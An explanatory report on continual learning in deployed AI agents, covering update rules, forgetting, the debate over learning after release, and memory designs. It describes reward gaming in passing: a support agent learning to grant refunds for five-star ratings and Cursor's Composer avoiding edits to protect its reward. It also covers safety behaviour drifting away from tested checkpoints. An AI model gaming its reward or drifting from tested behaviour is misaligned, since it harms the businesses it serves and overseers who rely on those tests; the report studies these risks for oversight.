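# Continual learning in deployed AI agents, and how to find out what an agent has learned

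## What it means for a deployed AI agent to keep learning

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and carry out tasks. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and do office work. In most agents, the model stops changing before release. In continual learning, the agent keeps learning after release and retains what it learns beyond a single session. The new learning should not destroy the old. Such an agent can stop repeating its mistakes, but it can also become different from the version its developers tested.

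### The usual life of a model

A language model is a neural network, and its abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers, then reward the answers that people or automatic checks score well. When training ends, they save the weights as a checkpoint and test it with benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), long conversations and trial jobs for agents. They also try to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming). If the results are good enough, the company releases the checkpoint, and some months later replaces it with a new version.

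The company then treats those results as true of the model that customers use. This is reasonable if the model is frozen. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) calls a system frozen if its behaviour does not adapt between turns of a conversation or between sessions. A frozen model can still give two different answers to the same question, because it picks its words partly at random, but a given input has the same distribution of possible outputs for every user on every day.

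People also use "frozen" more loosely, for any model whose weights stay the same. If a chatbot has fixed weights but keeps a growing file of facts about its user, its model is frozen in this sense, but the system as a whole is not, because its answers change as the file grows.

A frozen system changes only when a developer trains a new version or a customer pays for fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. Both are deliberate changes, so it is obvious when to run the tests again. An agent that learns as it works may change every few minutes, so there is no obvious time to retest it.

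### What an update is

The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work through linked professional assignments, includes a compact way of writing down what happens when an agent learns. Without the index that counts the updates, it is:

(θ_next, s_next) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and s for the memory, meaning whatever the agent keeps outside its weights between sessions, such as notes, past cases and written procedures. The letter e stands for the experience available for learning, such as records of what the agent did, what its tools returned and how people reacted. One e may bundle thousands of interactions, and it may include old records or examples that people supplied. U is the update rule, the procedure that takes the present weights, memory and experience and produces the next weights and memory. It could be a large training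 run or a few lines of software that prompt the model, at the end of each day, to write down anything worth remembering.

An update is any lasting change to θ or s that comes from experience. If neither changes, the agent has learned nothing that lasts. If the weights stay fixed, the equation becomes U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s_next), and all the learning goes into the memory. The CLE Team tested 17 combinations of model and agent software with fixed weights.

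The update rule U can itself change. For example, an agent's notes may come to include advice on how to take notes. That advice then affects the next update, so an overseer who approved one update rule at release is in effect running another. The CLE Team classifies retained changes that help an agent make later improvements as recursive self-improvement, and distinguishes them from accumulating knowledge about tasks.

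Some processes look like continual learning but don't meet the definition. In their survey of the field, *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that spends longer on a question, or drafts several answers and picks the best, usually returns to its earlier state after replying. Pacchiardi and colleagues also exclude one-off fine-tuning and ordinary new versions, since neither involves continuous, autonomous adaptation to experience. An agent that loses old skills as it gains new ones is still learning continually, though badly, so the part of the definition about not destroying old learning is more an aim than a requirement.

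### One lesson in three places

An online shop might have a support agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. Customers rate each conversation from one to five stars. After a while, the records show that customers who get instant refunds leave good ratings. The pattern is real, but the shop may not want its agent to act on it, because the ratings don't reflect what the refunds cost.

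Pacchiardi and colleagues sort continual learning into three levels by what changes in the system, and an agent could learn this lesson at any of them.

The lowest level is in-context learning, which happens within one session. A language model bases each reply on the text in its context window, the text it can take in at once, which includes what has already happened in the session. Suppose the support agent works through a morning's tickets in one session and sees the ratings as they arrive. By the thirtieth ticket, the window contains a dozen refunds followed by five-star ratings, and the agent starts to offer refunds sooner. Its weights haven't changed and it hasn't written any notes, so the afternoon session starts without anything it learned in the morning.

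Change within a session does not yet count as learning under the stricter definition, which requires learning to outlast the session. Pacchiardi and colleagues include it anyway, for a decent reason. Current models already lose accuracy over very long contexts, and their safeguards (the trained behaviours meant to prevent harm) can weaken over a long exchange. Their behaviour then differs from what the testers saw, even if it later changes back.

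Storage-based learning puts the lesson in an external store. At the end of the morning, the agent writes in its notes file, "Customers who get instant refunds leave good ratings." From the next day, its software loads the file at the start of every session, and the agent offers refunds early from the first ticket. In the equation, s has changed but θ has not. A manager at the shop can open the file, read the sentence and delete it. Pacchiardi and colleagues place several tools at this level, including chatbot memory features, written "skills" that an agent loads when it needs them, and retrieval-augmented generation, where software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input.

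In parameter-based learning, training stores the lesson in the model's weights. The firm that supplies the agent gathers a month of conversations and trains the model on them, using the star ratings as rewards. Many weights change slightly, and the agent then grants refunds more readily. The lesson is not written down as text, but it affects every session, even when the notes file is empty. It may also spread to behaviour the ratings did not cover, such as waiving the deadline for returns.

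Learning at one level can affect the others. If the supplier trains on conversations that took place while the note was in force, the note's influence passes into the weights, and the agent may go on refunding as before even after a manager deletes the note.

### What agents do at the end of 2026

Learning within a session is very common, since any chatbot that takes account of an earlier message does it. Stored memory is now common too. ChatGPT remembers details about its users and what they look up, and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code takes notes on users' preferences and feedback, as Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. According to the CLE Team, the work agents Claude Cowork, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, have set routines for memory and skills, and can choose what to keep and reuse within those routines.

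Developers still rarely change a model's weights after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe such changes as a matter of research, and according to Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn*, the experimental models are nowhere near the scale of a consumer product. At least one company is an exception. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, retrains its coding model Composer on the reactions of its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users, collects billions of tokens (the small units in which models read and write text) from their interactions with it, and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and, if nothing has become significantly worse, releases the new checkpoint. Each round takes about five hours, so Cursor can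 complete several in a day. A comparison on live users found modest gains. The agent's edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

It seems better to count Composer as continual learning, although one could object that each checkpoint is just a new version, which Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude. The experience comes from deployment, the cycle repeats around the clock, and their scheme allows for learning that updates one central model for everybody. Unlike the imagined notes file, Composer gives all its users the same changes, no matter whose reactions prompted them.

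More products may follow. The startup Noeri announced $110 million in funding in November 2026. Its home page, *The plural of intelligence*, advertises AIs that learn from every task and correction and upgrade their own tools and models. The page is a sales pitch, so it is weak evidence of how many agents retrain themselves today.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Companies have long had reason to be wary of changing the weights, because new training can erase what a network learned before. In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on the seventeen "ones" sums, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the "twos". *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the twos. Five rounds later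 they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none right. People forget more gradually, as Barnes and Underwood found in a 1959 experiment in which volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. It happens because a network stores each fact, such as 4+1=5, across many weights, and each weight helps store many facts. Training on sums involving 2 adjusts the weights to reduce errors on those sums, without accounting for the effect on sums involving 1. French pictures the network as a point in the space of all possible weight settings. Training moves it from a point that works for the old sums to one that works for the new sums, and along the way even a small change in the weights can destroy what the network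 had learned. Sharing weights also lets a network generalise to cases it has never seen, so engineers cannot simply eliminate it.

This reflects a more general difficulty known as the stability–plasticity problem. A learner has to be plastic enough to take in new things and stable enough to keep old ones. If the shop's supplier retrains the support agent heavily every night on that day's chats, the agent will learn a new returns policy by morning but may forget how to handle warranty claims, which are rare. If the supplier makes only tiny adjustments, the agent will remember how to handle warranty claims but take months to learn the new policy. Engineers can reduce the trade-off, for instance by mixing old examples into the new training.

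The catastrophic interference seen in the network that learned seventeen sums also occurs in modern language models, even after pre-training. Early work had given some reason to hope that pre-training would prevent it. French reports that when McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain, catastrophic interference disappeared from its later learning. Language is fairly regular, and pre-training covers an enormous sample of it. But in one study surveyed by Hou and colleagues, language models with one to seven billion weights lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as fine-tuning went on, and the larger models in that range lost more. Another study found that training on one new task after another eroded safety behaviour along with general ability.

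A model that fails a test of something it once learned may still have the knowledge. French describes networks that failed every test of their old material but then relearned it very quickly, and Hou and colleagues cite recent work in which a language model kept the underlying knowledge but stopped applying it to the task.

### What the overseer has to find out

Suppose two shops, one selling electronics and one selling flowers, buy the same support agent on the same day, and each copy keeps its own memory. Three months later the copies still have the same version number, but they have dealt with different customers and complaints, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect copies in this position to diverge. The agent's own actions also affect which requests it gets next. If word gets around that the electronics shop refunds instantly, more people will write in hoping for a refund, and their five-star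 ratings will reinforce the agent's habit of granting them. Agents can change in these ways without any attacker being involved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* outlines a similar case, in which a model gradually refuses less because being helpful repeatedly meant saying yes, until the original test of its refusals no longer reflects how it behaves.

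Whoever is responsible for the electronics shop's agent would want to compare its weights θ and memory s today with those at release. The changes in memory are text that a person can read, though someone who reads a note may still not know what the agent will do with it. The changes in the weights are a huge table of small numerical differences.

People often notice a change in the weights by its effects. At one point Composer learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it did not write. Cursor's engineers noticed because they were already monitoring the share of edits, which was falling, and they changed the reward. The electronics shop counts stars, which are going up, but that increase doesn't show what has changed in its agent.

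## Deciding whether an agent should learn after release

Preventing an agent from learning is the surest way to keep it from drifting. The electronics shop could insist on a support agent with fixed weights and no notes file, and the supplier's test results would still apply to the agent that customers use. Much of the AI industry would call this a waste. Many researchers see learning on the job as the main thing human workers can do that models can't.

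### The argument that models must learn on the job

The best-known version is Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that could do nearly all the work people do.) Patel, a podcast host, had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, pick clips to post and write essays with him. He rated their work 5 out of 10, but he was more bothered that a model had the same abilities after six months as on its first day. His human editors had become very good with practice, by noticing small things and working out what the audience liked.

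A user can keep improving the written instructions, but Patel thinks this is a poor way to teach. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes notes about it, which the next student has to play from alone. Models do adapt within a session. After Patel rewrote a few bad paragraphs, the model's next suggestions were good, but when the session ended, it lost what it had learned. Saving a summary didn't preserve enough. Claude Code would often undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel because the summary left out the reason for it.

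Companies could instead train a model on each task, but in a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel doubts that building a training pipeline for each one would save more than it cost. He describes a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that, but each lab prepares its slides in its own way, and Patel thinks most jobs involve a hundred such judgements a day.

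Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that he agreed. He pictures a superintelligence that starts out like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little, then learns to be a programmer or a doctor by trial and error after release. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed go further in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that every model needs constant updating because the world is far more complex than any model of it, though they also have a new company to promote.

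### The reply that context is enough

Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Patel has a systems problem, not a learning problem. Nobody has yet given a model the full record of their job, including all the messages, drafts, decisions and results. Everything on Lambert's newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens by one model's estimate, small enough to fit in a context window that already existed. He expects a system of frozen models with full job records and a good way to search them to look just like one that learns.

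The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that if a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a collection of them and load it at the start of every session. Likewise, a comment beside the code could record why a change improved it.

An agent that saves such examples for itself is learning after release, but in its memory rather than its weights. So Lambert and Mowshowitz give the electronics shop a reason not to update the weights, but their reasoning doesn't count against letting the agent keep a notes file.

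Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it looks. By February 2026, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he also doubted how much depended on it, saying that Claude Code users rarely complained that the model hadn't worked at their company for a year. Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the codebase is itself a written memory of the work. Amodei replied that this supported his point, because if a model can read in one session what takes a new employee six months to absorb, then reading serves the same purpose as learning. He said a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens.

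The disagreement is largely about how much of what an experienced worker knows is written down, or could be. The support agent can read the returns policy, but if the staff all know that parcels from one courier tend to arrive damaged and nobody has written this down, the agent can't read it. Patel also pointed out that models get worse at using their context as it grows. Amodei considers this an engineering problem, caused partly by training models on shorter contexts than they later have to handle.

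Another reply accepts that the weights should change but disputes that machine training differs in kind from human learning. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comment Mowshowitz reprints, thinks people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, could do the same. Models are worse than people at learning much from one example, and at judging their own work reliably while being trained to score well on those judgements. The second weakness is the more worrying one for a shop whose agent learns from star ratings. Greenblatt thinks both are matters of degree and are shrinking.

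### What agents have achieved since

Agents have become far more useful since Patel's first essay, and learning after release seems to have had little to do with it. In Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), a Chinese report on a podcast with two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas says he was writing code line by line eighteen months earlier, while a model could now do one or two days' work alone, like a junior colleague. On one set of mathematics tests, scores rose from 0% to over 60% within a year. These gains come mainly from new models, which developers train before release, and from what an agent reads during a task, though Claude Code's notes on its users may help a little.

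As a reason for caution about coding, Patel told Amodei about a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. The developers were working on code they already knew, where a model with no experience of the project is at the greatest disadvantage. But the study dates from 2025, before agents could work alone for a day.

Patel's own clips are a closer test. In September 2026, the page for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) carried an advertisement for a sponsor's agent, Grok Bot. According to the advertisement, his team uses the agent to match his notes to moments in a transcript, suggest edits from a text file of his preferences, and send him the best clips to review. An advertisement is weak evidence of quality, but this one describes an agent using a text file to help do part of the job that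 Patel had found frustrating. If his staff write the file, the agent has learned nothing, and if the agent adds to it, the additions are stored memory. Neither requires a change to the agent's weights.

Learning after release did matter for Cursor's coding model Composer, but the gains were modest.

All this is strong evidence against the idea that models can't do much valuable work until they learn on the job. It doesn't show whether an agent can match an editor who has worked with Patel for six months, which was his original test. In September 2026, Beren Millidge, the technology chief of the AI company Zyphra, still treated continual learning as unsolved. When Patel asked what technical obstacle could leave the world without superintelligence in 2036, Millidge answered that continual learning could remain unsolved and models could also fail to generalise, though he thought that outcome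 unlikely.

### How the forecasts stand

| Forecaster | Forecast | In December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that by 2032 an AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Open |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints | Even odds by the end of 2028, because AI will speed up AI research; weekly and then daily fine-tuning on the way | Open, though Cursor already retrains one model several times a day |
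| Lambert, in Interconnects, 2025 | Better use of people's records in 2026, and rapid adaptation from them in 2027 | Memory features are common; the rest is open |
| Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress*, December 2025 | Labs probably release a partial version in 2026; human level may take another 5 to 10 years | Partial versions exist |
| Douglas, in Transformer | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Not met |
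| Amodei, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, February 2026 | A "good chance" of solving it within a year or two | Open until early 2028 |

With less than four weeks left, Douglas's forecast has not come true if "solved" means that a widely used general model keeps learning from its work without losing old skills. Douglas could still argue about the word "satisfying", since agents with good notes now satisfy many of their users. More modest forecasts have done better. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that we can expect useful learning over 2026 and 2027 without a breakthrough, because models are getting better at using notes and long contexts. But the essay also reports that one model, Kimi K2.5, brought saved notes into conversations where they didn't belong.

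Someone choosing an agent today can decide whether to turn on a memory feature without waiting for human-level learning, so the forecasts matter less than they may seem to.

### Copies that pool their lessons

Copies of a model can merge what they learn, an advantage no human learner has. In his first essay, Patel imagined copies of a single model working throughout the economy, each learning a different job and feeding its lessons back into the same model. The model would in effect learn every job at once. Patel thought it might quickly become superintelligent even if nobody improved the underlying algorithms. Millidge suggested to him that specialised agents could do jobs and then return their lessons to a "hive mind" model, which would train on them in batches. Composer, which pools the reactions of all its users, is a small example.

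When Patel put the idea to Sutskever, he thought very rapid economic growth was possible but hard to predict, because the world is large and its parts move at different speeds. Patel himself later became more cautious. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, he wrote in December 2025, but the next thousand would learn less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything important that all the others had missed. He suspects that the gains follow a power law in the number of copies:

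L(N) = L(1) × N^α

Here L(N) is what N copies learn together, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Patel gives no value for α. If it were 0.5, a thousand copies would learn about 32 times as much as one, and a million copies would learn a thousand times as much. That is still far more than any person could learn, but each extra copy adds less than the one before.

A reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that some jobs involve a great many rare but important cases. In research, even the billionth copy of an agent might see something that no other copy had. Customer support probably has some such cases, but fewer than research. Most tickets are about late parcels and returns, which an agent can learn to handle from one busy shop's tickets. But a charger that catches fire once in fifty thousand sales may never come up in a given shop, while a supplier that pools the experience of five hundred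 shops would hear of it early. Pooling also spreads mistakes. If the agent learns in one shop that refunds earn five-star ratings, every shop gets an agent that gives refunds too easily. More serious tendencies could spread between copies in the same way.

### The argument from a changing world

Patel wants agents to learn so that they get better at a job. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, start from the fact that the job changes. They write about agents trained by reinforcement learning, and call an agent's rule for choosing actions its policy. Most developers train a policy, fix it and release it. Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change that it will then meet:

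- The agent's own actions change what comes next. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of video changes what its users like.
- The world changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent, such as seasons, markets and worn machinery.
- People change what they want from the agent, as when a shop tightens its refund policy.
- The agent meets things its training never covered, including rare disasters that it may treat as impossible.

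One argument for continued learning applies to what its proponents call measurable deployment, where the agent can't reach a perfect policy but still gets a reward signal after release. They argue that the best agent in that case never stops learning. They don't claim this of every agent, since a checkers program that has solved the game has nothing left to learn.

Learning after release has improved some products. In 2021, the ride company Lyft began matching drivers with riders using an algorithm that learned from each outcome as it came in. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and Lyft's annual revenue rose by over $30 million. Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. After this kind of training, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

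Behdin and colleagues dispute the view that a fixed policy is safer because people can test it thoroughly before release. They argue that the world soon changes, so the tests no longer show how the policy will behave. The policy then either gets worse in ways that may be unsafe, or needs people to step in, which also carries risks.

They are right about a policy that nobody ever updates, but some of the four sources of change are poor reasons for an agent to teach itself. When the electronics shop tightens its refund policy, someone has to tell the agent, because it can't learn the new rules from customers' star ratings. Learning can also make matters worse when the agent's actions change its customers, as the shop's easy refunds do. Lambert, who expects continual learning to arrive anyway, warns against wishing for this kind of training "when you're part of the environment".

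### Retraining on a schedule

A company can also retrain its agent every month or quarter and keep it fixed in between. Behdin and colleagues accept this as a legitimate way to learn, but they object that performance declines between rounds and recovers after each one. They also object that people decide when the agent changes and in what direction, when the agent might have found a better time itself.

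That human decision is a large part of scheduled retraining's appeal to an overseer. The interval between releases also leaves time for tests. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, points out that machine learning students are taught never to mix training with testing, and that training a model after release may invalidate its earlier safety tests. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, raises the same difficulty for alignment, since many current methods assume a single model that doesn't change. Under scheduled retraining, each release stays fixed until the next. Faults are also easier to trace, because when several learning systems run in parallel, it's hard to know which of them made a mistake, as Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer.

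Scheduled learning can be close to continual learning. In practice, a company chooses how long to wait between updates and what has to happen before the next one goes out. Cursor Tab gathers data and releases a new model every one and a half to two hours. Lyft alternated between policies in live experiments to check their effects before it released its algorithm worldwide.

A rough calculation helps with the length of the wait. Suppose a fixed agent's error rate rises steadily by d percentage points a week, and each retraining brings it back to where it started. If the company retrains every T weeks, the average cost of waiting is

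d × T / 2

percentage points. Say the electronics shop handles 10,000 tickets a week, and its agent's error rate rises by 0.2 points a week as new products come in. With retraining every four weeks, the average cost is 0.4 points, or 40 extra mistakes a week. Instant learning could save at most those 40. If one bad update slipped through and made the agent mishandle 5% of tickets, a single week of it would cause 500 mistakes and cancel more than twelve weeks of savings. These numbers are invented, and real change often comes in jumps, such as a product recall. But a company can estimate d from its own records, by running an old checkpoint on recent tickets.

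Full retraining is sometimes impractical. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied models that predict when machines at Bosch will need maintenance. The models had to handle 25 product configurations over five years, and the machines produced too much sensor data to store in full and retrain on repeatedly. Methods designed to learn new configurations without forgetting old ones cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and separate models for each configuration. But a new configuration came along only about every ten weeks, which leaves plenty of time to test each update before it goes live. Bosch therefore needs a method that retains what it has learned, but the models don't necessarily have to learn without human oversight.

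### Deciding a real case

Behdin and colleagues suggest that practitioners ask whether the system gets a continuing signal of how well it is doing, whether its performance falls if nobody intervenes, and whether periodic retraining is too costly, too slow or otherwise inadequate. If all three answers are yes, they say, a fixed policy leaves the system performing worse than it could. They add that people must be able to trust the signal, which rules out the shop's star ratings, even though there are plenty of them.

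How fast a domain changes matters only relative to how long it takes to retrain and test the agent. Demand for rides can shift within minutes when a concert ends, too quickly for monthly retraining to help Lyft. An electronics shop's range changes over weeks, and much of the new information comes in product sheets and policies that the agent can read. A company that keeps such documents up to date can often avoid having its agent learn from experience.

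How much harm errors do, and whether anyone can reverse it, matter as much as the speed of change. If Cursor Tab makes a bad suggestion, the programmer ignores it and the next model arrives within hours. A support agent that refunds too freely loses money every day until someone notices. Where a mistake could injure someone, faster updates are of little use unless developers can test them just as quickly. Behdin and colleagues advise keeping a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly.

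For the electronics shop, the best choice is probably an agent with fixed weights that the supplier retrains every month or so, plus a notes file that a manager reads. The shop would lose a little performance between retrainings. It should reconsider if its records show errors rising steeply within the month and it can find a better signal than star ratings.

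## Choosing where the agent stores what it learns

The arrangement that seems best for the electronics shop, a notes file plus monthly retraining, stores lessons both as text and in the model's main weights. An agent can also store lessons in a collection of past cases, an adapter, or a small network that changes while the agent reads. The choice affects how much the agent can retain, how much that costs, and whether anyone can later see what the agent has learned.

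### Notes and written procedures

The simplest option is a text file, like the shop's notes. It can hold facts, such as which courier damages parcels, or procedures, such as the steps for handling a warranty claim.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, who work for a company that makes memory software, measured how much an agent can gain this way in *Learning on the Job* (2026). Their agent attempted 97 simulated banking tasks four times each. Each task was a conversation with a customer played by another model, and the agent could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, it could write down one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". When it was told only whether it had succeeded, its average success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent with the same documents and no memory. When it also received the correct actions after each failure, its average was 2.6 times the no-memory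 agent's.

Those are large gains for a model with fixed weights. But the same tasks were repeated unchanged, so a rule written after the first attempt could serve almost as an answer key for the second. The feedback was also always correct, which a shop can't count on. The limits on saving rules do seem worth copying. The agent was allowed to save rules only after a conversation ended, and if it had failed without learning the right answer, it could record only what to avoid.

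A notes file takes up context window space that the agent also needs for its work, so someone eventually has to shorten it. Shortening can lose important information, as when Patel complained that a summary kept a decision but dropped the reason for it.

### Retrieved past cases

An agent can also keep the full record of each conversation and look it up when something similar happens. Typically, software turns each record into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, does the same with the new request, and puts the few records with the closest numbers into the context window. The store can grow far larger than the window, and the record of an unusual case keeps details that a rule would leave out.

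The agent can still forget. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes "functional forgetting", in which a record survives but ranks too low in searches for the agent to see it. The shop's one report of a charger catching fire could rank below three hundred reports of chargers that don't charge. Old records can also mislead the agent. If the shop used to accept returns for 60 days and now accepts them for 30, the agent's memory is full of conversations in which it correctly accepted a return on day 45.

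Some systems store what they learn outside the weights as activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads, instead of as text. The model then doesn't have to read the text again, but the saved activations work only with that model, and people can't easily read or edit them.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra trained weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The most common kind is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices, and LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

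W = W0 + BA

Here W0 is the original matrix, which doesn't change, and W is the matrix the agent uses. Suppose W0 is 4096 × 4096, or about 16.8 million numbers. With an adapter of rank 8, B is 4096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4096, so training adjusts 2 × 8 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the full matrix. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that B normally starts at zero. BA is then zero too, so the agent starts out identical to the tested model.

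The 0.39% should be little reassurance to an overseer, because the rank limits how many independent directions the change can take but not how large it can be. For example, doubling every number in B doubles the change.

The best direct comparison of adapters with text is in *Route to Remember*, by Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Amazon. They tested both methods with 1,438 questions about eight users' long conversation histories, taken from a benchmark. A model with nine billion weights first picked out the key facts from each session. One system stored these facts as text and retrieved the five closest to each question. Another trained a separate adapter for each user. During training, the model with the adapter answered practice questions without seeing the facts. The original model, which could see recent facts, scored each token of the answer, and the training adjusted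 the adapter to make the two models agree more closely.

The adapters got 59.9% of the questions right, compared with 47.8% for retrieval. Adapters trained on the same material by ordinary fine-tuning scored 36.9%, so the training method mattered more than whether the material was stored as text or in weights.

The adapters led only on recent facts. When the researchers asked the questions again 80 sessions later, the adapters had dropped to 32.4% and retrieval only to 40.1%. The adapters' lead over the best text method was also smaller on a larger model, at 9.4 points with four billion weights but 1.2 points with 27 billion. Leading agents probably use much larger models, so they may gain nothing from adapters.

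The adapters also made up specific details, such as salaries and body weights, when asked about things a user had never mentioned. Unlike a text system, an adapter has no records it can search to confirm that a fact is missing. The adapters declined such questions only because their training included examples of declining. Without those examples, accuracy on these questions fell from 88% to 1%. A support agent with this fault might quote warranty terms that the shop has never offered.

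Using both stores worked best. The adapter answered first, and software checked its answer against the text store. If the text didn't support the answer, the original model answered from the text instead. This raised the score to 66.1%. *SkillSmith* (Dery, Tjandra and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports better results when a model built new skills from both written knowledge and trained weights than when it used either alone.

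Adapters take many resources to create but few to use. Fang and colleagues estimate that an adapter breaks even after about 600 questions if the alternative is to load the whole history every time. If the alternative is retrieval, it takes on the order of 100,000 questions, even without counting the training run.

Most adapters are updated between jobs, but Ren and colleagues built a system that updates its adapter during a job. When the context window fills up, the agent writes questions and answers about what has happened so far, trains its adapter on them and clears the window. On models with four and eight billion weights, it did better than agents that kept summaries or retrieved records. Since the questions and answers aren't kept, a supervisor who wanted to know what the agent had retained would have to save them separately.

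### A memory module that changes as the agent reads

Titans, a design Google Research published on December 31, 2024, adds a small network, the memory module, whose weights change as the model reads. A language model normally looks back over earlier text through attention, which stores a key and a value for every token, so longer text takes more storage. The key is used to find the token again, and the value is the information the token contributes. Titans trains the memory module to produce the right value for each key, so the memory stays the same size however long the text gets.

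Pan and Behrouz (2026), in *Titan-Llama*, give the rule for updating the module after each chunk of text. With slightly simplified symbols, it is:

S_new = ηS − μg

M_new = (1 − α)M + S_new

M stands for the module's weights, and g is the gradient of the module's error, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed a little. The gradient tends to be larger when the text is surprising, so surprising text changes the weights more. The size of each step is set by μ (mu), while η (eta) is the share of the previous step, S, that carries over, and α (alpha) is the share of the old memory that fades with each update. The model learns how to set μ, η and α during its main training.

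The largest Titans model had only 760 million weights, according to Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026). After fine-tuning, Titans stayed above 90% accuracy on a test that required it to combine facts scattered across a million tokens. Titans did worse on a much smaller test in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), which proposes a rival kind of memory. There, a Titans module stored up to 50 facts perfectly but recalled only 0–40% of them when asked freely.

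Titan-Llama, from October 2026, adds such modules to an existing Llama model with one billion weights, which stay frozen. Pan and Behrouz limited four of the model's layers to a short stretch of recent text, then tested how much the modules could recover. On questions about long medical records, accuracy rose from 14.5% to 40.75%. But when the model had to find several items in 32,000 tokens, it scored 34.5%, compared with 83.5% for the ordinary model. *Decision Titan*, also from October 2026, uses the same kind of memory in reinforcement learning.

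All these tests measure what a model retains from one long text. That retention would count as continual learning only if the operator saved the module's weights for the next session, which could be expensive. Providers keep costs down by serving many users at once from the same weights, and Knoche points out that a separate memory for each user would undermine this.

### The main weights

Cursor retrains all of Composer's weights several times a day, so an agent can store lessons in its weights. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, and engineers have two long-established defences against it.

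One method is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. When the shop's supplier trains on this month's tickets, it adds some old warranty claims. If an update makes the model worse at handling warranty claims, the model makes errors on these examples, and the training corrects them. The supplier can keep real examples or have a model generate imitations. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which a small amount of replay, together with careful control of the training step size, let models with up to ten billion weights learn new collections of text with almost no loss on the old ones.

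But replay also repeats old examples that are no longer true. Replaying warranty claims settled under last year's policy, for example, would train the agent to follow that policy even after it had changed. When Fang and colleagues replayed earlier answers to their adapters, the adapters retained old facts better but did much worse on facts that had changed.

The other defence is a penalty for changing weights that matter to old skills. Its best-known form is elastic weight consolidation:

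L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Training minimizes the total, L. L_new is the error on the new material. θ_i is the current value of weight number i, and θ*_i is its value when the old training ended, so the bracket shows how far the weight has moved. F_i, known as the Fisher information, estimates how much the old performance depends on that weight. Σ adds up the penalties for all the weights, and λ (lambda) sets how much protecting the old skills matters relative to learning the new ones.

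Suppose λ is 1 and two weights each move by 0.2. The penalty is 0.2 for the first weight, if its F is 10, and 0.002 for the second, if its F is 0.1. Training will therefore mostly change the second weight.

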